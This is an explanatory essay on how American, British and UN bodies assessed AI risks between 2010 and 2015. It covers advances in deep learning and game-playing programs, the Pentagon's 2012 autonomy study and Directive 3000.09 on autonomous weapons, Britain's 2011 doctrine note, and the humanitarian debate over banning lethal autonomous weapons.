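# How governments assessed the risks of artificial intelligence, 2010 to 2015

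## What AI could do in 2010–2015, and who in government watched it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks thought to need human intelligence, such as understanding a question, recognising an object or choosing a move in a game. It dates from the 1950s, and the American military has funded part of it for most of the time since. In 2010, most specialists in computer vision believed that people would have to design programs by hand to recognise objects. By 2015, programs that had learned from examples made fewer mistakes on the standard test than a trained person did.

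Over the same years, officials in Washington, London and Geneva were deciding what to do about weapons that steer themselves, automated share trading, driverless cars and large stores of personal data. Meanwhile, a few researchers and technologists were warning about machines more capable than people. How governments judged these risks depended a good deal on which parts of the technology they could see, which offices examined it, and what terms those offices used.

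### Watson and Siri

In 2011, many people outside the field knew AI through Watson, an IBM question-answering computer that beat two champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Oberman (2011), in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs*, reported final totals of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* describes a machine that ran on 90 servers in ten racks and played without an internet connection, drawing on a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, novels and religious texts. For each clue, it ran hundreds of separate algorithms that proposed answers, looked for supporting evidence and scored every candidate. The more algorithms independently reached the same answer, the higher the machine's confidence, and it buzzed only when that confidence was high enough. The process took about three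 seconds. A team of more than two dozen people spent five years building the machine to play this one game.

Watson also made a famous mistake. Under the heading "US Cities", a clue asked for the city whose two largest airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago, with five question marks to show its low confidence. David Ferrucci, who led the project, had said that the aim was never to model the human brain. The Toronto answer illustrates that a system built this way could beat the best people on average and still fail where hardly any person would.

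On 28 February 2011, IBM brought Watson to Capitol Hill for an untelevised game against five members of Congress, to show the effect of technology on society, according to CBS News' *Rep. Rush Holt beats "Watson" in Jeopardy! challenge* (2011). Four of them lost. The fifth was Rush Holt of New Jersey, a nuclear physicist and former *Jeopardy!* champion, and PBS's *Congressman vs. the Machine* (2011) reports that he won by $8,600 to $6,200. In Roll Call's *HOH's One-Minute Recess* (2011), Holt said that Watson could be useful in medicine and air traffic control, but he doubted that a computer would replace a congressional staffer any time soon. One round against a strong player shows little about Watson's abilities, and Holt was not stating government policy. But it was natural for a well-informed official to see Watson as a tool for particular trades, with no bearing on human work in general.

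Apple (2011) launched Siri with the iPhone 4S on 4 October 2011, as "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". Siri began as military research funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funding agency. The research institute SRI led the part of DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns programme from which Siri came. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the programme at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI spun Siri off as a company in 2007, and Apple bought it in April 2010. At least one American government agency had therefore known this work, as its funder, for years before the public saw it.

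### Learning from pictures

The most important advance, deep learning, was less showy. It is a form of machine learning, which means building a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To write rules for recognising cats, a programmer must describe what a cat looks like in terms of edges and colours. With machine learning, the programmer supplies many labelled pictures, and a procedure adjusts numbers inside the system until its answers match the labels. In a neural network, those numbers are the strengths of connections between layers of simple units. Deep learning uses many such layers.

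Researchers in the 1980s already had a workable way to calculate how each connection affected a neural network's performance, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and much of the field gave up on them. The inventors of the 2012 system later said that these networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, explains that each picture had one official label but could show other objects too. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a program could offer five names and was counted as right if any of them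 matched the label. The "top-5 error" is the share of test pictures for which none of the five names matched the official label.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older methods. Many accounts give the winning figure as 15.3%, which is correct for a version the team trained on extra images, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that nobody entered a deep-learning system in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. In 2013 the vast majority of entrants used deep learning.

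| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (deep learning) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (deep learning) | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (deep learning) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (deep learning) | 3.57% |

The figure for 2015 comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human at about 5% on the same task. People sometimes described the 2015 result as "super-human", but the contest measured only the narrow skill of naming an object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. The superhuman AI that alarmed some researchers is a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, which ResNet could not do.

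The 2012 result mattered beyond its score because it took few resources and seemed likely to improve without new ideas. The Toronto team of three trained the network, which had 60 million adjustable numbers, in five to six days on two graphics cards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the team's paper, reported that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets. Specialists had mostly not expected this. In a prologue added about four years later, the three recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the method, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

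### Learning from a score

A game player, unlike a system learning from labelled photographs, may find out only much later whether a move was good. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for such problems, a system improves by trial and error from a reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this approach with deep learning. They worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following year.

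Their program played video games of the Atari 2600, a home console. Its inputs were the picture on the screen, the changes in the score, the end of each game and the list of possible joystick moves; nobody told it the rules. The network's job was to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from making move $a$ in situation $s$. A correct estimate has to satisfy, on average,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

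where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. In words, a move is worth what it earns now plus the discounted value of the best move it leaves open. Training consisted of playing, comparing the two sides of the equation, and nudging the network so as to shrink the gap. The researchers also stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, since successive frames of a game are too alike to learn from in order.

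The researchers tested the program on seven Atari games, using the same design and settings for each. It beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had reached the level of the best human players about twenty years earlier with a related method, but attempts to apply that method to chess and Go disappointed, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The Atari result was harder to dismiss as a special case because the same design and settings had worked on several different games.

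In February 2015 the group published a larger version in the journal *Nature*, covering 49 games, and reported a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes a scale on which random play counts as 0 and the tester as 100, though the program can score outside that range. Each game's score has to be read separately, because a large win on one game does not show how well the program plays another. Some games stayed hard, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), success across a set of 57 came only in 2020.

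### Why the period still counts as "before the boom"

The AI boom had already begun among researchers. The ImageNet competition drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Governments responded later, and *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2022) dates the run of national AI strategies and reports from 2016. By early 2020, at least 50 countries had a strategy or were writing one, according to a count it cites from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The United States followed the same pattern. In *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*, Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University finds that most of the Obama administration's work on AI came in its final year, beginning in May 2016 with a subcommittee meant to coordinate policy across more than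 20 federal agencies and offices.

The technical breakthrough came during the 2010–2015 period, and the first government AI strategies followed about four years later, just after the period ended. No government had an AI strategy in 2013, so a country without one was not behind its neighbours. Whether four years was too long depends on what a careful official could have concluded from a photo-labelling contest.

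### The offices that were looking

Before 2016, officials learned about AI through bodies with much wider duties. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the American president on science and oversees the council through which federal agencies coordinate their research. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, advises the Pentagon's leaders on science and technology. The National Intelligence Council writes long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies. Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet, and oversees studies of how technology may change the country. The states that belong to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, began meeting in Geneva in 2014 to discuss weapons that choose their own targets.

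Much of what such bodies publish is foresight, meaning studies of long-run trends that are intended to inform policy, not state it. A threat assessment is an official list of dangers judged serious enough to need attention now. A subject can appear in foresight reports for years without ever appearing in a threat assessment, so a mention of intelligent machines in a foresight report is weak evidence that anyone in power was worried about them.

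### The problem of vocabulary

A search of official papers from 2010 to 2015 for the phrase "artificial intelligence" will miss most of what governments did about it, because officials filed the work under the names of its uses. The Pentagon usually called it "autonomy", meaning a machine's ability to carry out a function within set limits without step-by-step human control. Elsewhere it was "robotics", "big data", "algorithmic trading" or "driverless cars". Even the DARPA programme behind Siri, which SRI's *Siri* describes as the largest known AI project in American history, was called Personalized Assistant that Learns.

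Governments began grouping all these things under "AI" when they wrote the strategies, but Ulnicane and colleagues found no agreed definition across the policy documents, which typically use the term to cover machine learning, algorithms, autonomous systems and the like.

The opposite danger is reading a later, broader definition of AI back into earlier papers. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns and taking action. Plenty of old military equipment fits that description. *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Slayton, 2020) takes its first example of the risks from the Patriot missile defence system, which failed in Saudi Arabia in 1991. Engineers had designed the Patriot to run for a few hours at a time, but in the Gulf War it ran for days. A timing error built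 up in its software, and it missed an incoming missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Defence officials could draw on this failure as a lesson about relying on automatic systems, but that does not mean they had thought about AI.

It makes sense to classify a system by what it did rather than by its label, and to credit officials only with the question they were asking. A rule for driverless cars counts as work on the risks of AI, but it does not show that the officials who wrote it had a view about machines in general, and they probably did not need one. A system's label determined which office handled it, and each office had its own statutes and its own idea of harm. In the United States, as Thierer notes, agencies of the Department of Transportation were responsible for driverless cars and drones, under powers they already held. No office was responsible for asking what would happen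 if the same method kept improving at everything at once.

### The positions

Defence officials mostly believed that thorough testing and clear human control would make autonomous weapons safe enough to use. Campaigners and a number of states wanted to ban such weapons before armies came to depend on them. Civil regulators dealt with new uses of AI as they appeared, sector by sector. A small group of researchers and technologists urged governments to prepare for superhuman AI because it could pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others wanted to defer that question because they thought it too distant or too uncertain to shape current policy, and the White House sided with them in a 2016 report.

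## Defence officials: autonomy as a problem of testing and control

Armed forces had automated parts of fighting long before 2010. A homing missile steers itself into its target. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships and bases, detects incoming fire and shoots at it without waiting for a person. Defence officials had years of experience with such weapons and mostly saw greater autonomy as an extension of them. A more autonomous weapon could break down, confuse its crew, be diverted by an enemy's decoy or be used for a job it wasn't designed for, but so could any other weapon. Engineers and armies already had ways to manage these risks, including careful design, realistic testing, training, and review by lawyers and senior officials.

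This view usefully directed attention to faults that engineers could find and repair, whereas a general alarm about thinking machines gave them nothing to change. It also took account of the harm that can come from restricting a machine. If a rocket is already heading for a base, requiring a person to approve every shot may let it land. The British Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) made this argument about the automatic guns that protected bases in Afghanistan from rockets, shells and mortar rounds. In its account, people had too little time to start the response themselves, and the damage from leaving the automatic mode off justified the risk of harming bystanders.

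Whether the view was adequate depends on whether tests and reviews could do what officials asked of them.

### The Defense Science Board's study

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a Defense Science Board report published in July 2012, gives the fullest American version of the argument. The task force behind it finished gathering evidence in October 2011.

The Pentagon's acquisition office issued the task force's instructions on 29 March 2010, and they leaned towards more autonomy from the start. The office asked the task force to look for missed opportunities and for "more aggressive application" of autonomy, to identify obstacles, including "failures of imagination", and to deliver a roadmap for realising autonomy's battlefield potential as fast as possible. It also asked about special testing needs and new vulnerabilities, especially those an enemy could exploit. It did not ask whether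 there were some decisions that commanders should never leave to machines. Three of the ten ordinary members worked for the arms companies Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The list of briefers includes six manufacturers and no human rights or humanitarian organisation.

In answer to the Pentagon's question, the Defense Science Board concluded that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. Its examples support that conclusion, but none involves choosing whom to attack. They are automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, automatic return to base after loss of the radio link, and route planning. Engineers had proved that all of these worked, but the services used them inconsistently.

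The board put part of the blame on the word "autonomy", which it said made journalists and some military leaders picture "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". In some cases, this fear was slowing adoption. The board wrote that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that the software contains the limits its designers chose. The board itself counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous.

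That definition makes the reassurance too easy to give. It covers both automatic landing and automatic target selection, but a good record with landing is little guide to target selection. Supervision "at some level" can mean anything from approving each shot to having switched the system on that morning. The claim that designers fix a machine's limits is also hard to reconcile with the board's own chapter on testing, where the board concedes that nobody could predict such a system's behaviour with certainty.

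Earlier Pentagon studies had ranked machines by "levels of autonomy". The Defense Science Board wanted the department to abandon these scales, because a drone may land itself, follow a route that its crew can change, and leave target identification entirely to a person, all on the same flight. The board proposed that designers instead ask which tasks the software does for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. They should also ask how that division of work should change during a mission, and what is lost elsewhere with each gain. For instance, software that gives the best answer in expected conditions tends to be brittle, coping badly when conditions change. The board said that more autonomous systems fail in new ways, and it linked these failures to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot missile system after the second Gulf War.

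The board found that no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it went to the field, because the military had put prototypes into service for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Existing test methods also did not suit such systems. A conventional test repeats a scripted exercise and compares the result with a written specification, but if a machine has to find its own way to a goal, nobody can write down the right response to every situation in advance. Safety staff on the Pentagon's test ranges often aborted a test when a vehicle left its scripted path, and in many cases the safety mechanism damaged or destroyed the vehicle. The board recommended research on new kinds of test case, better simulation, and models that predict what a system will do and state how uncertain the prediction is. It cited the confidence level that Watson attached to each answer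 as an example.

The Defense Science Board saw trust as the other half of the problem. Operators who doubt that software will work as intended will not use it, so the board wanted displays that show the basis for a machine's decisions and training that builds trust. It suggested starting this training before the machine exists, with a person playing the machine's part in exercises.

The board recognised the value of machine learning earlier than many specialists. A few months before the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest, it reported that systems which learn from data were generally more accurate and robust than hand-programmed systems, and it listed the military's neglect of them as a missed opportunity. It could have added that learning makes testing harder, because there are no written rules for a tester to check.

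The board also saw a threat from other countries' autonomous systems. More than 50 countries had bought unmanned surveillance vehicles, yet the board found little evidence that anyone was planning for an enemy's use of autonomous systems against the United States. It asked the intelligence agencies to write assessments of this threat. Autonomy thus came close to being officially treated as a present danger, but only when used by an enemy.

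### A critique from engineers

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), took the complaint about vocabulary further and called the term "autonomous system" a misnomer. No machine or person can perform competently in every situation, they argued, while even a thermostat can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. They described giving a lot of freedom to a machine with little competence as over-trust, and tightly controlling a competent one as under-reliance. Their example of under-reliance was NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious.

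The scheme that Bradshaw and colleagues proposed is more useful than the board's discussion of trust, because it allows for trust that is too high as well as too low. The board mostly wanted operators to trust their machines more, but under the scheme more trust is an improvement only where the machine is competent enough to justify it.

They also rejected the hope that machines simply replace people. Automating part of a job changes the rest of it, because someone must now set goals, watch the machine and step in when it fails, often with less knowledge of what is happening. The board had listed manpower savings among the likely benefits of autonomy, although it too warned that bad design could increase staffing. The article praises the board's report but is not an independent check on it, since one of its four authors, David Woods, had sat on the task force. The article's warning still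 matters because the defence officials' whole approach relied on human supervision. That supervision may be weakest at the moment of failure if the person watching the machine has lost track of the situation.

### Directive 3000.09

On 21 November 2012, four months after the board's report, the Department of Defense turned the approach into internal rules with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Paul Scharre, a civilian official in the office of the Secretary of Defense, led the working group that drafted it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy was responsible for the directive, and Ashton Carter signed it as deputy secretary. Carter had headed the acquisition office when it commissioned the board's study.

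The Department of Defense classified weapons by who selects the target. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Weapons that a person watches and can stop also count, and the Pentagon calls these "human-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as a person decides which of them to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles, which can lock on to a target after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will find only the chosen target. These categories somewhat resemble the levels that the board had wanted to abolish, but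 they are based on only one function, target selection.

The stated aim was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements". That means force that damages people or things its operators did not mean to attack, including incidental harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense gave a long list of possible causes:

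- human error, and failures in the interaction between people and machines;
- malfunctions, lost communications and coding mistakes;
- cyber attacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain;
- jamming, false signals, decoys and other enemy countermeasures;
- unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

Testers also had to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" that might arise when a system operated in a complex environment. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing what a machine might do on its own. Where the directive specifies what it means by "loss of control", it refers to unauthorised people gaining control of the system.

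The directive does not cover software for cyberspace operations, unarmed unmanned vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as wire-guided or laser-guided ones), mines or unexploded ordnance. The Department of Defense set general requirements for all other systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass rigorous and realistic tests, trained operators must find its controls easy to understand, and engineers must retest the software after any change. Who must approve the weapon depends on its intended use.

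| Intended use | Approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, lethal or non-lethal | Ordinary procurement procedures |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon that defends a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack and does not select people as targets | Ordinary procurement procedures |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment | Ordinary procurement procedures |
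| Any other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding |

The three officials are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Before formal development, they must make sure that the design leaves room for human judgment, and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended. They must also confirm that there are safeguards against failure and tampering, adequate plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must confirm that the weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions, including things an enemy might do, that its operators have training and doctrine to work from, and that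 lawyers have completed a full review.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the same three officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive any of these requirements except the legal review. Untested unmanned systems had reached Iraq and Afghanistan on the grounds of urgent need, so the waiver again allowed a practice that the board had blamed for much of the trouble.

The testing rules also had a weakness. After a software change, testers had to identify every new state the weapon could enter and test each one. The Defense Science Board had just warned that software that reacts to a changing environment was particularly hard to test for agencies used to such exhaustive checks, and had asked for research into new methods. The Pentagon made the acquisition office responsible for developing these methods, but a weapon could come up for approval before they existed.

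### Three weapons under the rules

The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator watches a video feed and picks each target. Because a person selects the target, the drone is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs only ordinary approval. If it carries laser-guided missiles that the crew steers, the missiles are exempt. Because nobody is on board, the Department of Defense added one condition, that if the radio link fails, the drone must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. This does not rule out an attack on a target that the operator chose before the link failed. If engineers later add software that picks new targets during a loss of contact, the drone moves into the class that needs senior approval before commanders may use it in that way.

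A base defence system that shoots down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, since it chooses its targets and fires without further human input. It still gets ordinary approval if there are people on the base, the system defends only its immediate surroundings, an operator can break off the engagement, and it does not select people as targets. If any of these conditions is not met, the three senior officials must approve it. They would have to approve the same system on a ship with no crew, or one that fired back at the people who launched the missile. Long use is a fair reason to treat missile defence as routine, but it does not prove that the systems are safe. The 1991 timing error happened in a Patriot battery, which does the same kind of work.

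A munition that finds and attacks vehicles by itself is hard to classify, because its category depends on how its users mean to employ it. If a crew has spotted a column of tanks and launches the munition so that its sensor switches on only near the column, the crew has chosen a specific group of targets, and the munition counts as semi-autonomous, like any fire-and-forget missile. If the crew instead sends it to circle for an hour over a district where enemy vehicles may turn up, the munition selects the target. Because it uses lethal force and is not defending a base, it does not qualify for any of the ordinary approval routes, and the three senior officials must approve it at both stages. Uses between these two are open to argument, because the Department of Defense set no limit on the size of the area or the length of the search beyond which a group of targets is no longer "specific".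 A service that wanted to avoid the review therefore had a reason to describe its intentions narrowly.

### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013 with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, raised detailed objections to the directive. Two days before the directive appeared, the two groups had called for a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. They welcomed the directive as the first policy by any country on such weapons and described it as "in effect a moratorium", with the possibility of waivers.

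The Pentagon's policy did not ban any uses of autonomous weapons. It listed those that could go through ordinary procurement and required three senior officials to review the rest, which they could approve. Human Rights Watch overstated the policy's restraint by treating this review as a waiver of a prohibition. The only waiver in the text is for urgent need. If anything, the lack of a ban makes the group's worries more pressing, because the circling munition could be fielded without anyone breaking or waiving a rule.

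The objection to the urgent-need waiver is that nobody defined "urgent need", and in wartime most needs look urgent. This is hard to answer. The best available reply is that the legal review still applies under a waiver and that senior officials must sign the request.

Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could recreate a real battlefield with an opponent who adapts, so it thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to prove in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances. It also cited Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, who thought the Pentagon's own list of possible failures showed how weak the whole project was, because most of the causes lie outside a developer's control. But Sharkey's objection would also apply to crewed aircraft and ordinary guided missiles, which are vulnerable to jamming and decoys too. The doubt about testing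 is the stronger objection. An official could reply that a demanding test protects the public, because a weapon that cannot pass it should not be approved, but this is true only if the three officials do refuse approval. The Pentagon asked for testing to a "sufficient" standard in view of the possible consequences, but the officials who decided what was sufficient worked for the department that wanted the weapon.

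Human Rights Watch also asked what "appropriate levels" of human judgment meant, and whether one operator would be enough to supervise a dozen weapons that chose their own targets. The Pentagon had a better defence on this point, because a gun with seconds to stop a rocket and a munition that searches for targets over a town need different amounts of human involvement. A single fixed rule would have been too strict for the gun or too lax for the munition. Human Rights Watch itself admitted that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage. But the flexible wording also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

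Other objections concerned the directive's scope and duration. It did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which carried out its own drone strikes. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that a Pentagon directive can bind only the military, so the president or Congress would have to close that gap. The directive would also lapse after ten years unless the Pentagon renewed it, but this limit came from a general instruction on Pentagon directives and was not a sign of weak commitment. Exports were permitted with approval under existing procedures, though the United States would lose exclusive control of a weapon once another country owned it. Human Rights Watch did not raise the exemption for cyberspace operations, which may have been the larger gap, since an autonomous program can do damage there without a vehicle or warhead.

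Finally, the group worried that voluntary restraint would not hold if other countries deployed such weapons first. An American official could use the same possibility to argue against restraint, since a country that bound itself alone would face those weapons without any of its own. The group saw it as a reason for a treaty, and campaigners soon took that demand to the United Nations.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, keeping the standard of appropriate human judgment and the two-stage review by senior officials. The new version added a working group to support the reviews and required AI-enabled weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

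### Britain's doctrine note

The British note on unmanned aircraft predates both American documents. The Ministry of Defence issued it on 30 March 2011 to prompt debate, and stated that it did not represent a consensus among its contributors. Shields explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for an air force journal, that doctrine notes go through less rigorous staff work than formal doctrine. The note therefore carries less weight than a directive signed by a deputy secretary, although it may be a better guide to what officers were thinking.

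The Ministry of Defence distinguished automated from autonomous systems. An automated aircraft follows preset rules, so anyone who knows them can predict what it will do. An autonomous aircraft, as the ministry defined it, would understand "higher level intent and direction" and decide how to carry it out, with a grasp of the situation equal to a person's. The ministry wrote that no aircraft in service or in development met that standard. The automatic guns in Afghanistan were automated under this definition, but would count as autonomous weapons under the American directive. A promise never to build autonomous weapons in the British sense would not have restricted any weapon that engineers could then make.

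The ministry's stated position was firmer: it had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain, though it wanted more automation where that made systems more effective. It did not specify how close to the firing of a weapon that intervention had to come. The distinction also fits learned systems poorly. A network like the Toronto one has nothing resembling a person's understanding, yet knowing every number inside it does not let anyone predict its answer to a new picture.

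The Ministry of Defence was more open than the Pentagon about where the technology was heading. It wrote that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal provided the system properly applied the law of armed conflict. Applying that law would be very difficult in practice, because telling fighters from civilians, and weighing harm to civilians against military gain, can require sophisticated judgement. The ministry thought a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to manage it, and that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. It reported a consensus that artificial intelligence, as opposed to "complex and clever automated systems", would arrive in five to fifteen years, though some estimates were far later.

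The Ministry of Defence held that legal responsibility stays with the last person to authorise the activity. This assumes that the weapon behaves predictably after receiving its orders, but the ministry expected predictability to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. It concluded that long missions in complex conditions would require some level of human supervision throughout, over a two-way data link. A complex weapon would probably also need to record its decisions for any later legal inquiry. An inspector could check for a data link and a log, but not for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

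Like the American board, the Ministry of Defence was concerned about terminology. It suggested that staff might say "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" when talking to the media, since "unmanned" could raise concerns about how much control people had. But it treated public unease as more than a misunderstanding. In discussing ethics, it observed that academics and science fiction writers had only tentatively explored when and how to use autonomous machines, and that real-world answers were now becoming necessary.

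Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, pointed out in *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues* (2011) that the ministry was setting out these issues for the first time. Its later article, *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, claims that the press coverage so alarmed the ministry that it took the note, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*, off its website for six months. The group is not a neutral witness to the ministry's motives, but if its account is right, officials had learned that discussing autonomous weapons openly could bring unwelcome press coverage. The government's page for the note now marks it as withdrawn and points readers to its replacement, which Drone Wars UK found bland.

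## Campaigners and states: whether machines may decide to kill

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and its partners at Harvard called for a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons, based on a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012). They wanted governments to act before anyone had built such a weapon. Defence officials had been working on how to make one do what its commander intended, but the campaigners thought it would be unacceptable even if it did.

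The subject reached the United Nations through Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) used the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons and called them "lethal autonomous robotics". Heyns leaned towards the campaigners but presented their opponents' case fairly enough that his report is a good place to compare the two.

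### Whether a machine could obey the laws of war

The campaigners relied on two rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may not target civilians or strike without discriminating between civilians and fighters. Under the rule of proportionality, they must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage they hope to gain before they attack.

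Heyns, drawing partly on *Losing Humanity*, expected machines to struggle with both distinction and proportionality. Sensors were not good enough, and the legal definition of a civilian was hard to turn into a computer program. In a counter-insurgency, fighters can often be identified only by their behaviour, so a soldier has to judge their intentions. A machine would also have to recognise when someone was too badly wounded to fight or was about to surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because the value of a target keeps changing during a conflict and lawyers define the test by notions such as good faith and what a "reasonable military commander" would do.

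Defenders of the weapons replied that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes act out of panic or revenge, and some of whom torture and rape. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once to save himself, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only after someone had fired at it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within the law. If such a robot obeyed the law better than people did, armies might even have a duty to use it. Some human rights groups had already made the same argument about "smart" bombs.

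Neither Arkin's proposed governor nor the prediction that machines could never comply was backed by measurements. Heyns thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. That seems right, but it weakens the case for a total ban, because an objection that holds in a crowded town but not on the open sea supports rules about where armies may use a weapon. The objection also depends on the state of the technology. Machines were quickly getting better at recognising objects in photographs, though that is a long way from judging what a stranger intends.

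### Who would answer for a death

Heyns considered whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon or political leaders could be held legally responsible for its effects, and found problems with the main candidates. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander who doesn't understand the weapon's programming may truthfully say he had no warning. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult, because victims would have to bring the case in a foreign country, often without money, and probably no single person at the firm would understand the whole machine. Heyns concluded that if nobody could properly be held responsible for a weapon's effects, armies should treat its use as unlawful.

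He also suggested that states could name the responsible person in advance, divide liability among several people, or amend the rules on commanders. They could fit recording devices and review the footage after every killing, which is more scrutiny than most soldiers get. Sweden later told other governments that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use in war, even when many people and machines share the decision. State responsibility answers the claim that nobody would be accountable, but it does less to deter unlawful killing because a state can't be imprisoned. Changes in the law could still close much of the gap, so the argument gives states a reason to hold the weapons back until they have made those changes, but not obviously a reason to ban them permanently.

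### Whether the delegation is wrong in itself

The moral objection would remain even if engineers and lawyers solved all of these problems. Heyns wrote that even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers. If it is wrong, no other consideration could justify using such a weapon. On this view, a human being has to make each decision to kill and take responsibility for it. Heyns found support in the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule that the conduct of war must respect the principle of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

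At the UN talks in Geneva in 2014, American delegates replied that machines don't make decisions, because people set the criteria and the weapon compares what its sensors detect with them. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive and by then worked at an American think tank, gave the same answer there. This is a useful correction to the campaigners' language, but it does not answer the objection. Heyns had himself written that a robot's autonomy is nothing like free will. He objected because no person would have considered the particular death, and an officer who sets criteria in advance has not considered the individual people who later match them.

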